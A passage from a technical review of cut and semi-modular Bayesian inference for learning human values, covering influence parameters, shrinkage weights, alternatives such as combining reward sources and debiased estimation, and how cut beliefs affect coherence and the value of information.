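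They applied this to a study of farming around the first cities of Mesopotamia. The archaeologists wanted to know whether farmers used less manure as settlements grew. They could estimate manuring from the nitrogen in ancient grain, but the manure level was missing for about half the observations. The suspect module predicts the manure level from the size of the site. The best λ was 0.82, which gave odds of 117 to 1 that manuring fell with size, while the cut posterior gave odds of only 5.5 to 1. A cut fills in the missing levels without using site size, which adds noise and pulls the estimated effect towards zero.

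Frazier and Nott later analysed the same question using a rule that targets estimation error in the effect of site size, which led them to a complete cut. The two methods have different aims, so neither result shows the other is wrong. But the strength of the archaeological conclusion changes about twentyfold between the two settings, and the data don't determine which aim to adopt.

The best λ can also depend on which data the analyst wants to predict. In the HPV example, the cut posterior best predicted the survey results, and the joint posterior best predicted the cancer cases. Carmona and Nicholls had expected this, because the cancer module is suspect and the survey module is reliable. An analyst who chose λ only to best predict cancer cases would let the faulty module distort the prevalence estimates.

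### Checking how far the modules conflict

A designer could also set the influence by checking whether the modules conflict. Frazier and Nott cite Chakraborty and colleagues (2022), who proposed choosing the averaging weight this way.

Suppose, for example, that ω is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if there were no bias. In the food example, the gap of 0.50 between the two averages is nearly five standard deviations, so ω is about two in a million, which is effectively a full cut. If the averages agreed exactly, ω would be 1.

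The rule is much less reliable for small biases. At the break-even bias, the gap averages one standard deviation, but chance moves it anywhere from zero to two standard deviations about two thirds of the time. The designer would then be reacting mostly to noise, choosing a weight anywhere from 1 to 0.05 when the best weight is 0.5.

More data doesn't necessarily solve this problem. If misspecification shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, as Frazier and Nott assume for close cases, no standard test can reliably identify the more accurate posterior, however large the sample size n becomes. If the misspecification stays a fixed size, a test eventually can, but only at sample sizes larger than those where a partial cut helps most.

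### The shrinkage weight

Frazier and Nott propose a weight that responds gradually to the disagreement. For a single parameter, it is

ω = min{1, (V_cut − V_joint) / (m_cut − m_joint)²}

where m and V are the mean and variance of each posterior. If the joint posterior is no narrower than the cut posterior, the weight is zero. For several parameters, they add up the variances and the squared gaps.

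The numerator is the variance the learner could avoid by using the suspect data. The denominator is the squared disagreement between the posteriors, a rough measure of the harm those data could do. If the disagreement is small enough to be explained by the cut estimate's extra noise, the weight is 1 and the learner uses the joint posterior. As the disagreement grows beyond that, the weight falls and the learner relies more on the cut posterior.

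The formula closely resembles the best possible weight. Suppose the joint estimate has bias B. Its random error is uncorrelated with the gap between the two estimates, because a correct joint model would already use all the information in the data. The mean squared error of the averaged estimate is then

V_cut − 2ω(V_cut − V_joint) + ω²(B² + V_cut − V_joint)

which is smallest at

ω = (V_cut − V_joint) / (B² + V_cut − V_joint)

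The denominator is the expected squared gap. The learner doesn't know B, so Frazier and Nott's formula uses the squared gap it actually observes.

In the food example, the variance saving is 0.0091 and the squared gap is 0.207, so ω is 0.044. The estimate moves from 0.20 to 0.18, and the learner assigns a 93% probability that the person prefers the healthy option.

Using one observed gap in place of the expected one makes the rule less accurate. At the break-even bias, the rule lowers the mean squared error from 0.0100 to about 0.0087, whereas a designer who knew the bias could reach 0.0055. With a bias of 0.5, the rule raises the error to about 0.0114, because chance variation in the gap makes the learner adjust its estimate by the wrong amount. So for a single parameter, the rule can do slightly worse than a plain cut.

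Frazier and Nott's simulation results were more favourable. In the example of 100 groups, one with an outlying average, they used the weight to estimate the noise in that group. With five measurements per group and a large outlier, the weight was essentially zero and the result matched the cut's. With 10 to 100 measurements and a smaller outlier, the expected error was 17% to 27% lower than the cut's, and also lower than the joint posterior's. The average weight in those cases was only 0.15 to 0.23.

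### When the cut estimate is inadmissible

An estimator is inadmissible if another estimator is at least as accurate on average whatever the truth is, and more accurate for some possible truths. Frazier and Nott proved that, under certain conditions, their weighted average is at least as accurate as point estimates from the cut posterior for every finite amount of misspecification, which makes those point estimates inadmissible.

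The theorem assumes that the trusted module is correct, that the fault in the suspect module shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and that the designer measures error with a smooth loss function, such as squared error. It describes what happens as the data grow without limit. It also has a condition on dimension. The total saving in variance must be at least twice the largest saving in any single direction, where a direction is a combination of parameters and the loss function determines how much each one matters. The numerator of the weight must be positive, but no more than

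2 · (total saving − 2 · largest saving)

If the saving is the same in every direction, this limit is zero with two directions and positive with three. Frazier and Nott's exact formula for the improvement, which applies to one particular loss function, also requires more than two parameters. This is because, as Charles Stein showed, pulling estimates of three or more quantities towards a common point can reduce their total error, even if the point is a poor guess. Here, a partial cut pulls the cut estimates towards the joint ones.

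The simulations set the numerator equal to the total saving, which meets the limit only if the total is at least four times the largest single saving. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the one-parameter results, although Frazier and Nott note that their condition is sufficient but may not be necessary. At the highest level of contamination in a simulation with two parameters in total, the average did slightly worse than the cut.

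For a value learner, whether the condition is met depends on what the cut protects. If β is the only shared parameter, improvement is possible in only one direction and the theorem doesn't apply. Adding parameters to the suspect module doesn't change this, because any improvement there comes from learning β more precisely. A cut that protects a reward function with dozens of features could meet the condition, provided the suspect data are informative about many of them.

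The theorem gives a weaker guarantee against the joint posterior, which the average beats only when the misspecification is large enough. When the suspect module is grossly wrong, the weight shrinks to zero and the average becomes the cut posterior. The theorem covers only accuracy, however, and whenever the weight is above zero, the credible intervals may contain the truth less often than they should.

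### Learning the influence parameter from held-out data

A learner cannot simply give λ a prior and estimate it along with everything else. The probability of a choice is at most 1, so raising it to a smaller power never makes it smaller. The powered likelihood is therefore highest at λ = 0 for any record of choices, even a sound one.

*Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* avoids this by setting some data aside. The learner forms a belief about θ₁ from the training data for each value of λ, then uses the held-out data to form a belief about λ itself. In the paper's experiments with two modules, the held-out data come from the trusted module. There are two ways to score them:

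- **The pooled score** is the probability of all the held-out data together. It favours values of λ for which the belief about θ₁ covers the best-fitting value, so it suits a learner that wants to estimate θ₁.
- **The product score** predicts each held-out observation separately and multiplies the probabilities. It suits a learner that wants to predict new observations.

Suppose the learner in the food example trains on 50 considered choices and all the shop choices, and holds out the other 50 considered choices. If both halves average 0.20, the pooled score favours λ = 0 over λ = 1 by about 160 to 1. But it favours λ = 0 over λ = 0.01 by only 1.05 to 1, so the learner can rule out the joint posterior without knowing exactly how strong the cut should be.

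The pooled score never determines λ exactly, even with unlimited held-out data. The learner can use those data to find the best-fitting θ₁, but still has only one training set for judging how well each λ covers it. The product score narrows to a single λ as held-out data accumulate, but the best λ for prediction generally differs from the best λ for estimation, so that value may be the wrong one. A value learner would usually want the pooled score.

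When trusted data are scarce, holding some out leaves even less for fitting the model. To reduce this loss, the paper refits the model to all the data after choosing λ, assuming that the same value still works with the larger set.

### A separate influence for each component

Some components of a suspect module may be more reliable than others. A copula model describes how each variable behaves alone and, separately, how the variables vary together. *Bayesian Modular Inference for Copula Models with Potentially Misspecified Marginals* (2026) treats the second part as reliable and each variable's own distribution as a separate suspect module with its own influence parameter.

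With d components, there are 2^d ways to choose which to cut fully and which to leave alone. The paper instead lets each influence take any value from 0 to 1 and searches for good values with Bayesian optimisation. This method fits a smooth approximation to the scores found so far and uses it to decide which values to try next. The user must supply the score, which can reward good predictions or an accurate account of how the variables are related.

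The paper applies the method to stock market volatility and the yields on two grades of corporate debt. The chosen influences were 1.00 for volatility, 0.61 for the safer debt and 0.00 for the riskier debt, with higher values for the series that the assumed distributions fitted better. The joint posterior implied a symmetric relationship between volatility and yields, whereas the partial cut implied a strongly asymmetric one, which was closer to the pattern in the raw data.

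Setting each component's influence according to whether it is misspecified is not always best. In a simulation with one correct and one misspecified component, the obvious choice was an influence of 1 for the correct component and 0 for the misspecified one. This improved the estimate of how the two were related but worsened the estimate of the correct component. The joint posterior had underestimated the relationship, which had limited the misspecified component's effect on the correct one. Correcting the relationship increased that effect. Intermediate influence values scored best overall.

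A value learner that uses demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and emergency stops could give each source its own influence, instead of choosing among the 16 ways to keep or fully cut each one. *Asking Smarter Questions* varies influence by task feature, in effect setting it to 1 for some features and 0 for others. A robot infers from patterns in a person's demonstrations which features they paid attention to. It keeps its belief about those features, discards what it inferred about the relevant features that the person neglected, and assumes that irrelevant features have almost no value. In simulation, starting from this edited belief improved on the standard method by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few questions.

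### Why a power differs from a lower β

Reducing the influence of a person's choices may sound the same as assuming a lower rationality coefficient. The two are different under noisy rationality. Raising the probability of option c to the power λ gives

P(c | r)^λ = exp(λβ · r(c)) / (Σ exp(β · r(c′)))^λ

whereas multiplying β by λ gives

exp(λβ · r(c)) / Σ exp(λβ · r(c′))

The numerators are the same. In the first formula, the power applies to the whole sum, and in the second, λ appears inside each term.

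Suppose a person values tea 2 points more than coffee, β is 1, and λ is 0.5.

| | Tea | Coffee | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original probabilities | 0.88 | 0.12 | 1 |
| Raised to the power 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.35 | 1.28 |
| β lowered to 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 1 |

The powered values only set how much the choice counts as evidence. They don't add up to one, so they are not a prediction of what the person will do. Rescaling them to add up to one would give exactly the last row, so a designer who turned the power into a proper behaviour model would be back to choosing β.

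Lowering β changes the inferred strength of a preference, whereas raising the likelihood to a power changes only the learner's confidence in it. Suppose the learner compares the hypothesis that tea is worth 2 more with the hypothesis that the person is indifferent. One choice of tea originally favours the first hypothesis by 1.76 to 1. With the power, this falls to 1.33 to 1, and with the lower β, to 1.46 to 1. The difference between the methods matters more over many choices. If the person chooses tea 88% of the time, the powered likelihood still fits best at a difference of 2, with a wider margin of error, but with β at 0.5, the best fit moves to a difference of 4.

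The two changes have the same effect in some simple cases. If the learner compares only "tea by 2" with "coffee by 2", the sums cancel and both changes give the same odds. In the food example, where the errors follow a bell curve, a power of 0.25 is equivalent to assuming the random error is twice as large. A designer who tests a method only on cases like these could miss the difference.

A lower β is therefore appropriate when the person chooses less reliably, which calibration tasks can measure. A power is appropriate when the designer doubts that the choices reflect values at all. The power doesn't correct the estimate by itself, because if the learner had only the shop record, its best estimate would be −0.30 at any λ above zero. The power helps by giving a better source more influence on the estimate.

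### When no reward function explains the behaviour

A learner can also adjust its confidence each time a person acts. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), by Bobu and colleagues, considers robots whose set of candidate reward functions may not include the true one. Tracking uncertainty over the candidates doesn't solve this, because it assumes that one of them is right. In their method, the robot estimates how well its candidates can explain a person's input, and gives the input less weight when none of them explains it well. They tested the method on a robot arm that learned from demonstrations and from people pushing it during a task.

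Suppose, for example, that a robot is carrying a cup and considers only two hypotheses, that the person wants it higher or that the person wants it lower. The person pushes the cup sideways, away from a laptop, and it happens to rise slightly. The robot compares this push with pushing straight up or straight down. On the "higher" hypothesis, the sideways push is worth 0.2, the upward push 1 and the downward push −1. On the "lower" hypothesis, the signs are reversed.

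With β fixed at 3, the push is about three times as probable under "higher" as under "lower". The robot becomes 76% sure that the person wants the cup higher, although the person was thinking about the laptop. Suppose instead that the robot starts by giving equal probability to β = 3 and β = 0, where the push would carry no information. Both hypotheses predict the push badly at β = 3, so the probability of β = 3 falls to 14%. The robot ends up only 54% sure that the person wants the cup higher, so it learns almost nothing from a push that neither hypothesis could explain.

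This sets the strength of the cut automatically, so a designer doesn't have to label the source as suspect. But it works only when the fault produces behaviour that no candidate fits. Temptation in the shop produces choices that fit "this person prefers cake" perfectly, so the learner's confidence would stay high. It would also stay high for the biased comparisons in which the worse answer wins three times out of four.

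### Why predictive scores can choose the wrong strength

Predictive scores have the same weakness. Suppose each setting in the food example will keep producing exactly the same averages, and the designer scores each λ by how well it predicts new choices. The joint posterior's expected log score is 0.12 higher than the cut's for a new shop choice and 0.10 lower for a new considered choice. If the test data contain ten shop choices for every considered one, as the original records do, λ = 1 scores best and the learner infers a preference for cake.

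Giving the shop its own bias parameter doesn't make the score more useful. When λ changes the estimated preference, the second step adjusts the estimated shop effect to compensate, so very different estimates of what the person values can predict shop choices almost equally well.

A designer can avoid the worst of this by scoring only on trusted evidence, such as held-out considered choices or calibration tasks with known rewards. In the food example, this would select a λ close to zero. The choice of λ then depends on which evidence the designer trusts, just as a full cut does. If the person's considered choices are idealised, scoring on them will favour a strong cut and preserve the error.

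## Alternatives to cutting

A cut is hard to use when a designer can see that two sources conflict but can't tell which one is wrong, or when they suspect a fault that affects all the data.

### Spreading belief across conflicting sources

Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, give the example of Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but almost always eats cake. A method that learns from her words infers that she prefers toast, while one that learns from her choices infers that she prefers cake. Perhaps she said she wanted toast to impress her friends, or she wants to eat healthily but gives in to temptation. At least one method is confidently wrong, and the two results alone don't show which.

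The standard Bayesian approach multiplies the two likelihoods, which does not express this doubt. Every candidate reward function makes at least one source very improbable, so the product is tiny everywhere, and normalizing it can produce a confident belief in something neither source supports. In the food example, the joint posterior has a standard deviation of 0.03. The standard deviation would be the same if both records had averaged 0.20, with no conflict, because it depends only on the assumed noise and the number of choices.

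The alternative takes two finished reward functions as its input and returns a probability distribution over reward functions. Each reward function is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of cakes and slices of toast in a kitchen. Krasheninnikov and colleagues assume that the learner will have to act before it knows which source is right and can gather more information later. They therefore set four requirements for the distribution:

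1. It should include every reward function that takes each feature's weight from one source or the other, in case different features are wrong in different sources.
2. It should include all the trade-offs between features that lie between those of the two sources.
3. If both sources lead to the same behaviour, most reward functions in the distribution should lead to it too.
4. The behaviours that the two sources favour should be about equally probable.

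To illustrate the second requirement, they describe an assistant that can book Alice a nine-hour flight for $1, a five-hour flight for $2, a two-hour flight for $6 or a one-hour flight for $9. One source implies that she would pay $9 to save an hour, which favours the fastest flight, and the other implies about 11 cents, which favours the cheapest. If an hour is worth $1 to her, the $2 flight is best, and if it is worth $2, the $6 flight is best. A learner that considered only the two extremes would never choose the $2 or $6 flight.

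Their main algorithm, Multitask Inverse Reward Design, works as follows:

1. Draw a random number b between 0 and 1.
2. Simulate a set of action sequences. Each comes from a noisily rational planner that pursues the first reward function with probability b and the second otherwise.
3. Use inverse reinforcement learning to find the single reward function that best explains the whole set.
4. Repeat these steps to build up a distribution.

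A noisily rational planner that follows one of the resulting reward functions produces, on average, a blend of the features that the two sources would have produced. The true reward is a weighted sum of the same features, so the blend is at least as good as what the worse source would have produced. Averaging the two reward functions doesn't provide even this modest guarantee. In one of the paper's examples, each source's reward function leads to an option with a certain feature, but the average of the two leads to an option without it. If the person cared mainly about that feature, following the average would be worse than following either source.

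The algorithm meets the third and fourth requirements but not the first two. A variant that simulates planners for every mixture of feature weights meets the first, second and fourth requirements, but only a weak form of the third. It also loses the guarantee, because a mixture can lead to worse behaviour than either source.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues compared seven methods in a small simulated kitchen. The agent could turn flour into pasta, or into dough and then into cake or toast, and couldn't undo any step. It avoided steps that would stop it from satisfying other reward functions in its distribution. In one test, the first source gave cake a weight of 3, the second gave toast a weight of 3, and both gave pasta a weight of 1. With the main algorithm, the agent made dough so that it could still make cake or toast. With the variant, it kept the flour in case the person really wanted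 pasta. The third requirement favours making dough and the first favours keeping the flour, so the better choice depends on how much the designer trusts the sources where they agree.

In another test, both sources favoured cake, with weights of 1 and about 0.1. Multiplying the likelihoods, with an assumed standard deviation of 1 for each source, gave a weight of 0.55 ± 0.71. That leaves a 22% chance that the person dislikes cake, and the agent did not bake one, though it did with every other method. A fixed assumption about noise can therefore make a learner too unsure when its sources agree, as well as too sure when they conflict.

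The main algorithm and its variant were also the least likely to favour one food just because its source used larger numbers. However, they sometimes left the agent doing nothing because the inferred reward functions gave dough a negative weight. These results come from a toy environment with five random seeds per test. The method also needs a full run of inverse reinforcement learning for every sample, and the environment's dynamics must already be known.

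In the food example, this approach would leave the learner roughly undecided between the healthy option and cake, whereas the cut makes it 98% sure of the healthy option. Indecision is better if the designer has no reason to trust the considered choices, but otherwise it wastes good evidence. The algorithm also doesn't account for how much data each source provides, unless the designer adjusts how it draws b. Its main weakness is that it treats a preference as settled when both sources share the same error, which would happen if the same advertising influenced what Alice says and what she buys.

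### Weakening the whole likelihood

A learner can also give all its data less weight by using generalised Bayesian inference with a learning rate, ν, below 1, which widens the posterior. The designer supplies the usual model and data and doesn't have to divide them into trusted and suspect parts.

*Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* illustrates this with a measurement problem much like the food example. If the prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and so does the random error in each of n choices, then

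mean of the posterior = nν/(1 + nν) · average of the choices

variance of the posterior = 1/(1 + nν)

Changing the learning rate therefore has the same effect as changing the number of choices. With ν = 0.01, the 1,100 food choices count as 11, and the estimate is −0.23 ± 0.29. The learner is much less confident, but it still puts the chance that the person prefers cake at 79%. Lowering ν further moves the estimate towards the prior mean of 0, not towards 0.20, the average of the considered choices. The 95% interval includes 0.20 only if ν is below about 0.017, and at that rate the 100 sound choices count for fewer than two.

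This approach is better suited to overcounted evidence. Suppose a shopper decides once and then puts ten identical yoghurts in the basket. A learner that treats these as ten independent choices will be overconfident, and if all its data is overcounted in this way, a learning rate of 0.1 corrects the overconfidence. The best estimate doesn't need to change, because the data already favoured the right values.

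Statisticians have proposed many ways to choose the learning rate. Some match the width of the posterior to the real sampling variation in the estimate. Others, such as SafeBayes (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2017), which predicts observations in sequence, use predictive accuracy. Prediction may give little guidance when there is plenty of data. *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* cites a 2025 result that, as data accumulate, predictions become almost the same at any fixed learning rate.

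A more serious problem for a value learner is that these methods are designed to predict well, or to produce a posterior that covers the parameter value that predicts best. Under misspecification, this pseudo-true value may be far from the person's real values. In the biased comparisons described earlier, the pseudo-true reward favours the worse answer and fits the data perfectly, so a method that matches the posterior's width to the sampling variation would leave ν at 1. The learner would then become confident in the wrong reward function as quickly as under ordinary Bayesian inference.

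### Widening the behaviour model

Another approach is to make the behaviour model broad enough to include the truth. Adding a bias term with a prior, as in the food example, is a simple case. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* develops a more general version for cases where people rate an AI system's behaviour without fully understanding it.

The paper describes behaviour by its features and assumes that the evaluator gives each feature a fixed weight. The true value of a piece of behaviour is the weighted sum of the features it actually has, and the evaluator's rating is the weighted sum of the features they believe it has. A learner that knows both sets of features can infer the weights from the ratings, then apply those weights to the actual features to calculate true values.

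In one example, a girl called Alice rates four stories, and the learner wants to know how much she likes rule-breaking, non-linear plots, scariness and moral lessons. Her ratings give four equations with four unknowns:

| Features Alice sees in the story | Her rating |
|---|---|
| Rule-breaking and a moral lesson | −3 |
| A non-linear plot and a moral lesson | 1 |
| Scariness and a moral lesson | 0 |
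| A non-linear plot (strength 3) and moral lessons (strength 2) | 4 |

The only solution is −2 for rule-breaking, 2 for non-linear plots, 1 for scariness and −1 for moral lessons. If the stories are varied enough, we can predict how much Alice would like any other story from just four ratings.

The approach becomes more useful when evaluators make mistakes, as in the earlier example of code with an undetected security flaw. Suppose an evaluator gives valid code a weight of 2 and security flaws a weight of −5, but rates a flawed program at 2 because they miss the flaw. A learner that assumes they saw the flaw will infer that flaws don't matter to them, while one that models their beliefs correctly will infer nothing about flaws from the rating.

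If the evaluator notices the same flaw in a second program and rates it −3, the second learner can work out the correct weight of −5. To the first learner, the two programs look identical but have different ratings, so its best compromise is a weight of −2.5, half the true penalty. The evaluator therefore has to notice only some of the flaws, but the learner has to know which ones.

No designer knows an evaluator's beliefs this precisely, so the paper introduces *belief model covering*. One belief model covers another if it can reproduce every combination of true values and ratings that the other allows. The learner can use any model that covers the true one, provided that the ratings determine the true value of every behaviour under the broader model. Any set of weights that reproduces the ratings then gives the right values.

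The second condition limits how broad the model can be. In another of the paper's examples, an evaluator watches a robot hand press a button in a grid of four squares. The evaluator looks from below and can't tell the upper row from the lower one. A broad model might allow rewards that overvalue pressing in one position by 1 point and undervalue pressing in its mirror image by 1 point. The evaluator considers both positions equally likely, so these errors cancel out and every rating stays the same. The broad model includes the true rewards, but the learner still can't identify them. The designer can remove this ambiguity by requiring mirrored positions to have equal rewards.

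The broadest possible behaviour model would allow any connection between values and behaviour. It would include the true one, but Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result shows that a learner using it could infer nothing about what the person wants. Widening a model therefore helps only if the designer can also justify some restrictions.

The paper suggests building a covering model from a foundation model, a large AI model trained on broad data. The model's internal activations would stand in for the features. The learner would first show the model only what the evaluator saw, tell it to think like a typical evaluator, and find weights that turn its activations into the evaluator's ratings. The learner would then show the model the full behaviour without this instruction and apply the same weights to the resulting activations.

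This works only if the first set of activations reflects the evaluator's blind spots. The paper calls this the most speculative part of the proposal, because a model whose output imitates an evaluator may still internally represent what the evaluator missed. The paper is theoretical and doesn't test the idea. It also assumes that evaluators turn their beliefs into ratings exactly as described, so the proposal doesn't protect against temptation, habit or any other bias that affects ratings in a different way.

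### Correcting for errors in auxiliary estimates

Analysts often have to estimate quantities they don't care about in order to estimate one they do care about. Errors in these auxiliary quantities normally carry over into the result, but debiased estimation uses a correction that can remove most of their effect.

*Bayesian Semi-supervised Inference via a Debiased Modeling Approach* (Sert, Chakrabortty and Bhattacharya, 2025) applies the idea to estimating an average. Suppose a company wants to know the average satisfaction of its 10,000 users. It has everyone's clicks, but only 100 randomly chosen users have answered a survey. A model that predicts satisfaction from clicks gives an average of 7.0 for all users. For the 100 who answered, it predicts an average of 6.8, but their actual average is 6.0. The model's predictions are therefore about 0.8 too high on average, and the corrected estimate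 is 6.2.

Sert and colleagues proved that, with enough data, their posterior centres on the true average even if the prediction model is misspecified. It is also at least as precise as an estimate from the survey answers alone. The method uses the clicks without taking on their bias, whereas a cut that used only the survey would discard them. But the survey answers must be correct and come from a representative sample, and a value learner has no such record of people's true rewards for everyday choices.

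Van der Laan and colleagues developed a debiased estimation method for inverse reinforcement learning that again assumes noisy rationality and a known discount factor. The method uses sequences of choices to estimate a chosen quantity, such as the difference in value between two ways of acting, and gives a confidence interval for it.

The calculation requires estimates of how often people choose each action in each situation and of what happens next. Flexible machine-learning methods can estimate both, but they learn slowly and often leave some bias. The correction for this bias compares the predicted value of the action at each observed step with the reward plus the predicted value of the next situation. It gives more weight to steps that would be more common under the behaviour being evaluated. Another term adjusts for errors in the estimated choice probabilities.

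After the correction, only squares and products of the errors in the auxiliary estimates remain. If each estimate is off by about 0.1, the remaining error is around 0.01, about the same as the ordinary sampling error with 10,000 sequences. The auxiliary estimates can therefore be fairly rough without spoiling the result.

In simulations that satisfied its assumptions, the method reduced the bias in the estimated value of a fixed way of acting from 0.082 to 0.014 with 10,000 sequences, and its 95% intervals contained the true value 97% of the time. With 2,500 sequences, the bias fell only from 0.046 to 0.036, and the typical error barely changed.

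None of this protects against a false rule connecting choices to values. One of the paper's applications to real data shows how much the rule matters. Van der Laan and colleagues reanalysed 731 illnesses from a 1987 survey. On each day of an illness, workers decided whether to work and whether to see a doctor. With a discount factor of 0.90, they estimated that ruling out doctor's visits during the first three days would raise the expected reward by 0.38 (95% interval 0.31 to 0.46).

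Noisy rationality can wrongly imply that patients are better off without access to a doctor. Suppose a patient sees a doctor on 5% of days. With β = 1, the inferred reward of a visit relative to staying away is log(0.05/0.95), or about −2.9. If the visits are mistakes, preventing them raises the average reward by 0.05 × 2.9, or about 0.15 a day.

The same formula describes a patient who always chooses the best option but has reasons that the data doesn't record, such as unusually bad symptoms. If those reasons count towards the patient's welfare, removing the option lowers that welfare by log(1/0.95), or about 0.05 a day. Both interpretations predict identical choices, so neither more data nor a better correction can show which is right. The narrow interval around 0.38 includes uncertainty in the estimates but not uncertainty about what the choices mean.

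The other application concerns contraception. Using records of 2,104 couples, van der Laan and colleagues estimated that removing the option of sterilisation would raise the expected reward by 0.35 at the same discount factor. This figure has the same problem of interpretation. They also estimated that the expected number of births would change by less than 0.01 per couple, because most of those affected would switch to temporary contraception. This prediction also depends on noisy rationality, but researchers could check it against what couples do when sterilisation isn't available.

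### Comparison with the cut posterior

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Errors it limits | Errors it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut posterior | Data from a trusted module and a suspect one | A belief whose shared parameters rest on the trusted data alone | Effects of the suspect module's faults on shared parameters | Faults in the trusted module |
| Spreading belief across sources | Two conflicting reward functions | A distribution over reward functions | Misplaced confidence in one source | Errors that both sources share |
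| Weakening the whole likelihood | All the data, one model and a learning rate | A wider posterior | Overconfidence from overcounted evidence | Bias in a consistent direction |
| Widening the behaviour model | Ratings and a broad model of what evaluators believe | The reward functions that fit the ratings | Mistaken beliefs that the model covers | Biases outside the model, and ambiguity if it is too broad |
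| Debiased estimation | Sequences of choices and an assumed choice rule | An estimate of one quantity, with an interval | Modest errors in estimated choice probabilities and dynamics | A false rule connecting choices to values |

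## Acting and asking questions on a cut belief

A value learner uses its beliefs to choose actions and to decide what to find out next. Most of decision theory's guarantees about these choices assume that the beliefs are ordinary posteriors. Only some of the guarantees hold for a cut posterior.

### The order of the evidence

An ordinary Bayesian learner reaches the same belief whether it processes its data all at once or in batches, and in whatever order the batches arrive. Carmona and Nicholls call this property coherence. They proved that cut and semi-modular updates also have it if the influence parameter stays fixed. Without coherence, a learner's view of someone's values could depend on which records arrived first.

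Nicholls, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Valid belief updates for prequentially additive loss functions arising in Semi-Modular Inference*, extend this result to other partial cuts. In ordinary inference, each batch adds its own log probability to the total, so the order makes no difference. The cut posterior also divides by the feedback term, p(Y | θ₁), which is harder to split into batches. The first batch of suspect data, Y_a, changes the belief about θ₂, and so changes how probable the second batch, Y_b, is. The logarithms add up only if the learner calculates the second one from its updated belief:

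log p(Y_a | θ₁) + log p(Y_b | Y_a, θ₁) = log p(Y_a, Y_b | θ₁)

Nicholls and colleagues call this prequential additivity and prove that it is enough for coherence. It holds for the cut posterior and for semi-modular posteriors that apply the power either before or after averaging over θ₂, although they know of no practical way to compute the posterior when the power is applied after. It also holds for a new partial cut that treats each suspect observation as known only to within some margin. The margin is easier to interpret than a power because it is in the same units as the data. In the HPV example, a power of 0.1 predicts the cancer counts about as well as a margin of eight cases does. The median count is 162, so the change is mild, even though a power of 0.1 sounds close to a full cut.

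In the food example, the learner reaches the same cut posterior whichever record arrives first, as long as it keeps applying the cut. In the version with no shop effect, if it cuts the first 500 shop choices and then uses the cut posterior as an ordinary prior for the other 500, its estimate falls from 0.20 to −0.22.

Changing the influence parameter λ partway through causes a similar problem. If the learner uses λ = 0.01 for the first 500 shop choices and λ = 0.1 for the rest, the record counts as 55 choices and the estimate is 0.02, compared with −0.05 when λ is 0.1 throughout. The theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes a fixed λ. A learner that adjusts λ should therefore store its data and recalculate from the beginning.

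Nicholls and colleagues acknowledge that coherence is not an obvious requirement when the model is misspecified, though they consider it desirable if the model treats observations as independent given its parameters. They also note that the posterior bootstrap, which gives more reliable intervals, is not coherent.

### The value of free information

I. J. Good proved in 1967 that a rational agent never expects to lose by making a free observation before it acts. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, points out that Frank Ramsey and Janina Hosiasson had anticipated the result. In symbols,

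Σ p(E) · max EU(a | E) ≥ max EU(a)

where the sum runs over the possible results E, EU(a) is the expected utility of action a, and each maximum is over the available actions. The proof is short. The agent could ignore the observation and take the action that looks best now, which on average would give exactly the right-hand side. Choosing the best action for each result can only match or improve on this.

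*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) sets out the main premises. The agent must maximise expected utility, and the observation must not change its options or utilities. The agent must also be certain that it will update by conditionalisation, meaning that after seeing E it will adopt the probabilities it now assigns given E. Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* shows that an agent without this certainty can be rationally required to refuse free, relevant information.

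A cut learner breaks the conditionalisation premise by design, because it keeps suspect data from changing its belief about θ₁ even when conditioning on those data under its own model would change it. Neth doesn't discuss cuts, so the consequences given here are inferred from the definition of the cut posterior, not taken from published results.

Suppose a learner is 60% sure that a person prefers the healthy option to cake, and has to serve one of them. It can first watch the person make a choice in the shop, and its model says that such choices match the person's preference 80% of the time. An ordinary learner would serve whatever the person chose, and would expect to be right 80% of the time instead of 60%. A cut learner would still be 60% sure after either choice, so it would serve the healthy option. It therefore expects no benefit from watching, and would not watch if doing so took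 even slight effort.

This is a loss if the model is right, but Good's theorem only concerns what a learner expects under its own model. Suppose temptation makes people choose cake 80% of the time whatever they prefer. The ordinary learner would then serve the preferred option only 44% of the time, while expecting to do so 80% of the time.

A partial cut can also make a single observation too weak to change the learner's decision. With λ = 0.1, the learner would change its decision only after seeing cake chosen three more times than the healthy option.

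Trusted evidence keeps its full value for decisions that depend only on θ₁, because the learner updates on it as usual. A cut learner that chooses its own questions will therefore ask only the trusted source about θ₁. This is sensible as long as the sources are correctly labelled as trusted or suspect. If they aren't, the learner has no reason to collect the suspect data that might expose the mistake, so the designer would have to schedule checks. A wrong β can also lead a learner to ask the wrong questions, as the calibration experiments showed.

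### When a cut learner should refuse information

Suspect evidence can have negative value for decisions about θ₂. Suppose calibration shows a 90% chance that a person reads a two-button drinks menu correctly and a 10% chance that they read it backwards. A cut stops the person's button presses from changing this belief. The learner's prior gives a 95% chance that the person prefers tea. The person always presses the button they think will bring their preferred drink.

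| Button pressed | Probability | Ordinary belief in tea | Cut belief in tea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | 86% | 99% | 90% |
| Coffee | 14% | 68% | 10% |
| Average | | 95% | 79% |

If the person presses coffee, an ordinary learner infers that they probably misread the menu. The cut prevents that inference, so a learner that uses it stays 90% sure that the person read the menu correctly and becomes 90% sure that they want coffee. By its own model, this learner will serve the right drink 95% of the time if it doesn't look at the button and 90% of the time if it does. If it can predict how it will update, it should not look, even though looking itself has no penalty.

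The last row of the table shows that the cut learner also violates conservation of expected evidence, the rule that an ordinary learner's current belief always equals the average of the beliefs it expects to hold later. The cut learner is 95% sure of tea now but expects to be only 79% sure on average after looking.

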